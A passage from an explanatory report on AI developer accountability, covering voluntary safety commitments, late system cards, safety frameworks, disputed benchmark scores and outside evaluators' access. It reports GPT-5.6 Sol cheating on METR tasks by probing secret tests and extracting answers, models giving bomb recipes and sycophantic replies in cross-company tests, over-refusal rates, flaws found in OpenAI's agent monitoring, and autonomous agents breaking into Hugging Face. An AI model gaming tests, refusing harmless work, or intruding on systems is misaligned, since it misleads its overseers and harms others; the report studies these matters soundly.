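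Reporting to government was much rarer. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored the point for it, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, direct access to their models. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing documents about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave no credit toward that commitment for information that was already public.

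### Late and missing system cards

The best-known failures to report came a few months after Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, but took about three weeks to publish a system card. Google said that the release was experimental and that the documentation would follow when the model became generally available. The first version of the card had little detail on tests for dangerous abilities. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Calling the release experimental is a weak defense, because the public could already use the model and was exposed to whatever risks it had.

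OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card. It told the news site TechCrunch that there wouldn't be one, because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This reason has some merit, because the July 2023 commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 among the examples. They covered GPT-4.1 if "current" means July 2023, but not if the frontier moves as companies release better models, since OpenAI already had more capable models on sale. In the September 2023 version, the White House compared each new model with the same company's most advanced one, which also favors OpenAI. But on this reading, a company doesn't have to publish a report on a widely used new model if it already has a better one.

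xAI, which never made the 2023 White House commitments but did sign at Seoul, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card about six weeks later. In all these cases the delay mattered because people make their first decisions about a model, including whether to build products on it, in its first weeks.

In 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all publishing system cards, and since January a California law has required large developers to report on new frontier models. Davies and Bearman examined what these three developers disclose about monitoring their models' reasoning and found that a card can still leave out a good deal.

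### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it will test for severe risks, what level of risk it considers intolerable, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest clause, in which companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below the level they set.

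The companies write these frameworks for the public. Governments set no common thresholds, so the companies set their own, and according to Tech Monitor they promised to take advice from outsiders, such as governments, when doing so. No common body checks whether a company follows its framework. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, but said regulation would have to accompany them.

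The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 signatories that have published one. An earlier version listed 11, including xAI, whose framework was still a draft, but not Nvidia. Ten of the 20 signatories therefore seem to have met the deadline with a finished framework.

| Safety framework | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
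| Finished by about the time of the Paris summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | 10 |
| Draft at first, finished later | xAI | 1 |
| Published later | Nvidia | 1 |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks across its models | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| None on METR's list | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

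IBM summarized its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts both as failures, bringing the total to eight of the 20 companies. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, as well as companies from France, the United States, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Five of the ten companies that met the deadline (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver) had a framework before the end of 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the Seoul summit. The summit did not prompt Anthropic's or OpenAI's frameworks, but it may well have prompted the cluster published just before the Paris summit.

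METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the frameworks share: tests for severe risks, information security to protect the model, safeguards on how people can use it, and arrangements for holding the company to its own rules. The frameworks may still differ in how demanding they are.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how companies identify, analyze, treat and govern risk. The scores were low, but Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, concede that this may be natural for a young field, since they drew on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their more serious criticism, which doesn't depend on that comparison, concerns vagueness. Governments had asked the companies to supply the detail that the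 White House commitments lacked, but Stelling and colleagues found the promises in the frameworks so vague that a reader often can't predict what a company will do, or determine afterwards whether it did what it promised.

An outside review could at least establish whether a company follows the clear parts of its framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews and names two companies, Anthropic and G42, that had promised to commission them. But a company can also pass a compliance review by changing its framework instead of its conduct.

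### When a company rewrites its own criteria

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its best-known promise was that if Anthropic's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, the company would stop training more capable ones until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic removed this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause training if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

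Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. The company feared that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and that Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also argued that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, and that tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. In place of the pause, it promised more disclosure through a public roadmap of its safety goals and regular risk reports.

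Chris Painter of METR told Time that he found the change understandable but took it as a sign that the world was poorly prepared for AI catastrophes. He liked the emphasis on risk reports but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually with no single moment that causes alarm.

Another objection to the new condition is that Anthropic no longer promises to pause in a close race, when the promise matters most because a company is most tempted to carry on. Anthropic could reply that a pause by one company also does the least good in a close race. That may be true, but if so, it was equally true in 2023, when the company made the promise and got credit for it.

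The revision may not break the Seoul commitments. The clause about not developing a dangerous model has no exception for a close race, so a company that went ahead for that reason would seem to violate it. But the clause applies only once risks exceed thresholds that the company sets itself. An auditor who compared Anthropic's conduct with its policy might therefore report full compliance in 2026 for a decision that would have been a clear breach in 2025. Readers would first have to compare the versions of the policy to notice the difference. Anthropic at least announced and explained the change, so outsiders could object.

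### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023, the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers as part of the Hiroshima Process. They then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, to find a way to monitor whether companies followed it. In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire that asks companies to describe how they manage risks and apply the code, and it publishes their answers.

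Nobody audits the answers. The OECD lists the organizations that take part, but CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD doesn't endorse or certify them. The companies that pledged to join the first round included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The size of the first round depends on the date of the count. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists reports from 19 organizations in the first batch, and the OECD's later analysis drew on 20. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now puts the round's total at 25.

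That analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), found that large technology companies tended to have more developed practices than other organizations, especially for assessing risks to society. Watermarks and similar labels for AI-generated content were still uncommon outside some of the large firms. These findings are based on what organizations reported, and large companies have more staff to write thorough answers, so some of their apparent lead may come from fuller reporting.

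Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, summarizes proposals for improving the framework. They include more structured questions, so that readers can compare answers, and more openness about auditing, so that readers can distinguish what a company has done from what it intends to do. Openness about auditing would matter more, because readers can't tell from a questionnaire alone whether "We test our models for dangerous abilities before release" describes a procedure that a company follows every time or one that it hopes to follow.

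In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler second version, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms, and opened it to companies that deploy AI as well as developers. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, and its next review was to draw on reports submitted by September 1. Some of those companies may not follow through, and even if they all did, their reports wouldn't show that the leading developers had become more open. A small firm that builds a customer-service product on another company's model can fill in the new questionnaire, but it knows little about how that model was made.

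### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026, is the first of the four schemes in which companies promise to let an outsider check their controls. They agreed to four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems;
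- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the others and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord's four clauses in full. The Accord provides for auditors, but none of the clauses requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or send them to the government. The 2023 commitments did include public reports, though nobody had to check them.

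The auditor checks whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. A company with modest controls that work could get a better report than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail. Common standards would reduce this problem, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to write some. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

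CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on December 3, 2026. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. They will also "aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, so an industry body will help shape the rules its own members have to meet.

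Wang and colleagues concluded from the 2023 commitments that promises should specify what counts as keeping them, suit the companies that make them, and be verifiable by the public. The Accord suits its companies somewhat better because it concerns those that train and deploy frontier models, although Nvidia is best known for its chips. The new deadlines also make a few promises easy to judge. By early 2027 it should be clear whether a company has hired an auditor and whether its board committee has met, if the company discloses this. The terms each company agrees to will affect how much the auditor can examine and what it finds.

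## What happens when outsiders repeat a developer's benchmark results?

A benchmark score is easier to check than most promises to governments, because anyone with access to the model and the tasks can rerun the test. Outsiders have sometimes got a very different score. In the best-documented cases, the developer's score was real, but it came from a test that used a different version of the model, more computing power per answer or different software, and readers either didn't know this or forgot it.

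### Why two honest runs can differ

In the biology example from the first section, a developer's model scored 41% on 200 questions, and an evaluator using better prompts got 67%. Prompts are one part of the harness, and the rest of it can matter just as much. For instance, if the harness deletes a model's reasoning after every step, the model has to work out its plan again each time.

Models usually do better when the computing budget lets them write out more reasoning before they answer. They also score higher with more attempts if one success is enough. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of solving it at least once in four independent attempts.

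Two runs of the same benchmark may also use different tasks. Benchmark publishers add tasks, fix faulty ones, and often keep a private set alongside the public one. With the same harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which uses games the public can't see.

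When a model cheats, for example by finding the answer key, scorers also have to decide whether to count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success or throw it out. Some of the difference between any two runs is due to chance. A model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a different set of 200 questions on the same subject would have given a slightly different score.

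### How much can chance explain?

Treat each task as a coin toss that the model wins with probability *p*. One toss has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent tosses has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is the square root of that:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 41% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.41 × 0.59/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A score falls within two standard errors of the model's true rate about 95% of the time, so a score of 41% is compatible with true rates from about 34% to 48%.

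When two scores come from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The evaluator's 67% has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the figure for the gap is √(3.5² + 3.3²), or about 4.8 points. The actual gap of 26 points is more than five times its standard error, so chance can't plausibly explain it. If the evaluator had got 46%, the gap would have been 5 points, with a standard error of about 5. Two runs of equally capable systems would differ by at least that much nearly a third of the time. Each side would need about 750 questions for a 5-point gap to pass the usual 95% test.

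A faithful replication uses the same 200 questions, so the two runs are best compared on only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. A 5-point gap is ten questions. If the second run got ten questions right that the first got wrong, and missed none that the first got right, chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce such a one-sided split only about once in 500 tries. Chance easily explains the same gap if the second run gained 40 questions and lost 30.

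These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Twenty questions about one experiment carry less information than twenty questions about different experiments, so the real error is often larger than the formula gives. A larger sample reduces only chance error. If the harness deletes the model's reasoning, even a test with 10,000 questions will understate what the model can do.

### o3 on FrontierMath

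The best-known failed replication involves an older score on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI claimed 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but when it announced its o3 model in December 2024, other models were solving about 2% of the problems. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a livestream that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing power for each answer.

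OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI tested it within days. It scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed. OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound from a version that used more computing power than the public one, according to a TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana. OpenAI said that the released model was "tuned for speed" (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*).

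The 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance. FrontierMath's core has 300 problems, and even if each side had used only 150 of them, the standard error of the gap would have been about 4.3 points. The two runs may also have differed in their harnesses and in the exact problems they used, so computing power may not explain the whole gap.

Epoch's test partly confirmed OpenAI's results. In December, OpenAI had also published a lower score for o3 with less computing power, and Epoch's result matched it. Readers who remembered only the 25% figure in April would have expected too much from the product. OpenAI could have prevented most of the confusion by restating the score for the model it released.

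OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath's 300 core problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, and Epoch conceded that it had not explained this clearly enough to the public or to the problems' contributors. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch kept a separate set to itself, which is a sensible precaution because a model that does much better on the shared problems than on equally hard hidden ones has probably seen the answers. But outsiders could not verify the verbal agreement itself.

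### Llama 4 and the best of 27

LMArena, now called Arena, runs a leaderboard based on people's preferences. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. The chance that model A beats model B is 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), where A and B are their scores, so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes.

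In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Users were confused because the Maverick they could use didn't seem that good. Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The score was a real measurement of that version but a poor guide to the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement reproduced on the blog Birchtree. LMArena changed its rules in response.

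Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raised a broader problem with the same leaderboard. A company could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They used samples of the leaderboard's votes between January and March 2025 to identify 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on LMArena's separate leaderboard for images. The startup Reka had one private version, and academic laboratories had none.

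Picking the highest of several versions' scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good. Each score is the true value plus some chance error, and the highest score is likely to have a positive error. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

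Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was only noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, since each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, but it doesn't address the objection that a company can submit several entries and publish only the highest score. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points. The better of two identical entries would then exceed the true score by 6 points on average, and the best of 27 would exceed it by about 21.

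The two sides also disputed the size of the effect. The summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 private versions, while its main text gives about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena pointed out that these figures came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen how much the versions varied. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it said that even this would vanish as new votes came in. More votes shrink the standard error, so advantages of 11 and 21 points can both be right for different numbers of votes, but neither supports a claim of 100 points from luck alone.

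If the versions really differ in quality, some of the gain from choosing the best one is legitimate. Arena argued that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. That defense is fair if the company then releases that model, but Meta had not released the version of Maverick it submitted.

The researchers also found that companies with more entries received more data about what voters like. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. LMArena showed some companies' models far more often than others. It had also quietly stopped showing 205 models, compared with 47 that it had officially retired. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

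To see whether the data helped, the researchers trained a model on different amounts of it. The largest amount raised the model's win rate on a related benchmark, Arena-Hard, by 112% in relative terms. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result need not carry over to human voters. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard's rankings and Arena's. That is reassuring for ordinary models, but the correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of question.

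Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that anyone could submit as many versions as Arena's capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It promised to state the policy more explicitly and to mark retired models. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would label the winner's score "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes would serve as a replication, which is a good remedy for the luck involved in choosing the highest scorer, but readers still wouldn't learn how the other versions did.

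### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

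| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
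| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It supplies everything a model needs to solve each game, but the model itself selects what to write in the visible notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

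OpenAI had argued for such features two months earlier, after its researchers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argued that this setup was closer to how people use its models.

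The Provider Adapter score is more useful for judging how Astra performs with OpenAI's own software, but the Standard score is better for comparing Astra with another company's model because it avoids mixing the quality of the model with that of the software around it. The Standard harness is not perfectly neutral, since it disadvantages models trained to rely on stored reasoning. ARC Prize responds that a truly general intelligence should manage without special help. That is reasonable for a test of general intelligence but less relevant to a customer choosing a product.

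The popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with its 62.7% involves different effort settings as well as different harnesses, because Astra got the first score at high effort and the second at maximum effort. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is about 36 points. News reports made a worse comparison when they set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage had done this. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a large gain for two OpenAI models released within a few months of each other.

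ARC Prize's own test also confirmed a developer's claim. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9%, and ARC Prize, which controls the hidden games, reports the same score. OpenAI's announcement quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, so the company may simply have repeated the nonprofit's figure, but either way an outsider measured it. The headline did not name the harness, and ARC Prize now labels both kinds of score on its leaderboard.

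### How should a scorer count cheating?

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes successfully half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to check its work. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

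| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheat as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success treats skill at finding loopholes as skill at software engineering. Discarding the attempt works only if the tasks the model cheats on are otherwise typical. By discarding attempts, METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide. The full suite of 228 tasks has only five that take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

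METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, but it had to base this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

Someone who repeated the test might get a fourth result. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and the prompts in the harness also affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators who apply the same rule could still get different results.

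### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Developers can also serve as outside testers for each other. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on August 27. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this was a test of robustness, because neither company was trying to reproduce the other's scores. The models are old now, but the exercise is still the main example of its kind.

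Anthropic ran the same tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the main test. Starting from 250 prompts, an AI agent built on Claude invented situations and played the user. A second copy of Claude then scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, usually with the tested model's identity hidden.

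Anthropic's researchers found none of their own or OpenAI's models "egregiously misaligned", but all of them behaved in worrying ways at times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with harmful requests, usually after a simple direct request, and gave bomb recipes and advice on planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily, and some eventually encouraged users who seemed delusional. Overall, o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better, though it refused harmless requests more often, in about 4% of these extreme scenarios.

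OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at keeping a secret password and at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario errors by the automatic grader caused most of the difference. On questions designed to tempt a model into making up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while the OpenAI models refused less often and made up more facts.

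Each company had a commercial reason to make the other look bad, yet both reported some results in which the rival did better. Those results are more credible than most because they went against the reporting company's interest, and a Claude judge favoring Claude would not explain o3's good results. But the companies exchanged their findings before publication, and each chose its own tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI both warned against precise comparisons. Each had switched off some of the safety filters that normally surround its models, so the findings don't describe what an ordinary customer would see. Anthropic couldn't use any of its tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools didn't work with that model. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions reused attacks that people had developed against OpenAI's models, so they were probably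 easier for Claude to resist.

OpenAI said that the good results Anthropic reported for OpenAI's reasoning models matched what OpenAI had found internally. Outsiders can read Anthropic's results but not the internal ones, so they cannot check whether the two match.

The companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had neared a more formal agreement. Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026) reports that each company would have received access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, adds that the talks took place earlier in 2026 and that the deal excluded unreleased models.

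Rai describes the negotiations as ongoing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a claim that the companies abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. He takes the claim secondhand from a podcast's summary of the reporting, but the word "neared" in The Information's headline fits it better than Rai's account. Ehsan suggests that a company might fear showing a rival where its model fails, or giving the rival enough output to train a cheaper imitation, but he offers no evidence that either fear ended these talks.

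### What outsiders can't repeat

Some published scores come from models that nobody outside the company can use. In April 2025 outsiders couldn't test the version of o3 behind the 25% figure, because OpenAI had released a different one. The same problem arises when a developer reports on a model it uses only internally or withdraws an old model. If the company still has the model, it could let an evaluator test it privately, but the public would have to rely on the evaluator.

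In other cases the model is public but the test is private. Anyone can buy access to a model and try it on ARC-AGI-3's public games, but only ARC Prize can run the official test on the hidden ones. The official games are hidden because developers may train on public tasks, by accident or on purpose, and a high score then no longer shows that a model can handle something new. A secret test that an independent body runs for every company is therefore often more trustworthy than a public one that anybody can repeat, though this advantage doesn't extend to a secret test that the developer wrote, ran and scored itself.

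Even when both the model and the tasks are available, a replication may fail for lack of instructions or money. Of the developers in the 2025 transparency index, only IBM had published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk evaluation. A single run of Astra on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, which a well-funded institute can afford but most university researchers can't. Private reasoning is another obstacle. ARC Prize can confirm Astra's score but can't fully examine how the model reached it, because the Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's reasoning between requests without letting ARC Prize read it.

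Many of the most important safety claims combine these problems. For example, a developer may report that an unreleased model, with its filters off, failed a secret test of weapons knowledge. Publishing the questions could help an attacker, and releasing the unfiltered model could do more harm. Outsiders can check such a claim only if the developer gives them access.

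## What access do invited evaluators get, and what may they publish?

Invited evaluators usually sign a confidentiality agreement, see what the developer chooses to show them and, in many cases, need its approval to publish. Between 2023 and late 2026, their access expanded from early versions of a model to an office inside the company, but their right to publish expanded more slowly.

### Tests before release

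Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to outside testers, including ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. ARC Evals had not tested the final version or fine-tuned the model itself, and it wanted to do both to judge the launched model's dangerous abilities reliably. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the group's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots, with no formal commitment of access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave testers of its o3 model the final release candidates as well as early versions.

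Government testers got written agreements sooner. The US AI Safety Institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered tests before and after release. In November 2024 the institute published its first results, from a test of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it ran jointly with its British counterpart. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that jailbreaks got the model to give answers its safeguards should have prevented, so at least some unflattering results reached the public.

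The two institutes are now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes OpenAI's agreements with them as voluntary, so a company can decline a test. In September 2026, Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model to the British institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

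Private evaluators work under contracts, and OpenAI published parts of some of these contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators could get models with fewer safeguards, and several organizations could read the models' raw reasoning. In return, evaluators had to get OpenAI's written approval for anything they wanted to publish. OpenAI said it used these reviews to protect confidential information and check facts.

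The contracts define confidential information very broadly. It includes the terms of the agreement and anything an evaluator discovers by using a model that is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. A finding therefore becomes easier to publish once OpenAI releases the model. If OpenAI shelves the model or keeps it for internal use, the evaluator needs written permission to reveal the finding, so a discovery alarming enough to stop a release would be among the hardest to publish. However, one of the excerpts ends most of the confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets.

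The cuts can be small. METR's Lucas Sato listed what the public version of METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 left out: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't verify that, but they can use his list to ask about the missing items.

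METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on similar terms in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the test. Legal review protects trade secrets, but it is harder to see why a communications team should approve a safety finding.

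An evaluator can also decline to give a formal assessment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, examined a version of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 but declined to give one, according to its *Scheming research*.

### Evaluators move inside

Testing a model reveals little about how its developer uses it internally or how the developer would notice if it misbehaved. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report therefore drew on internal documents and staff interviews. According to METR's *Updates*, by March 2026 a METR employee had also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

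METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked with an escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood had no right to disclose those redactions on their own, though they said they expected more openness in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

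Redwood and METR also investigated the most serious AI security incident of that summer, in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

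OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

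The admission is to their credit, and better contracts wouldn't solve the problem it describes. Even an evaluator with an unlimited right to publish has a reason to soften its criticism if it hopes to be invited back. Changes in emphasis and tone are also harder for readers to notice than a blacked-out paragraph.

### The four-company pilot

In February and March 2026, METR tried a different arrangement, examining Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and publishing a single report on them. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence about whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public evidence of its own METR could use publicly, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

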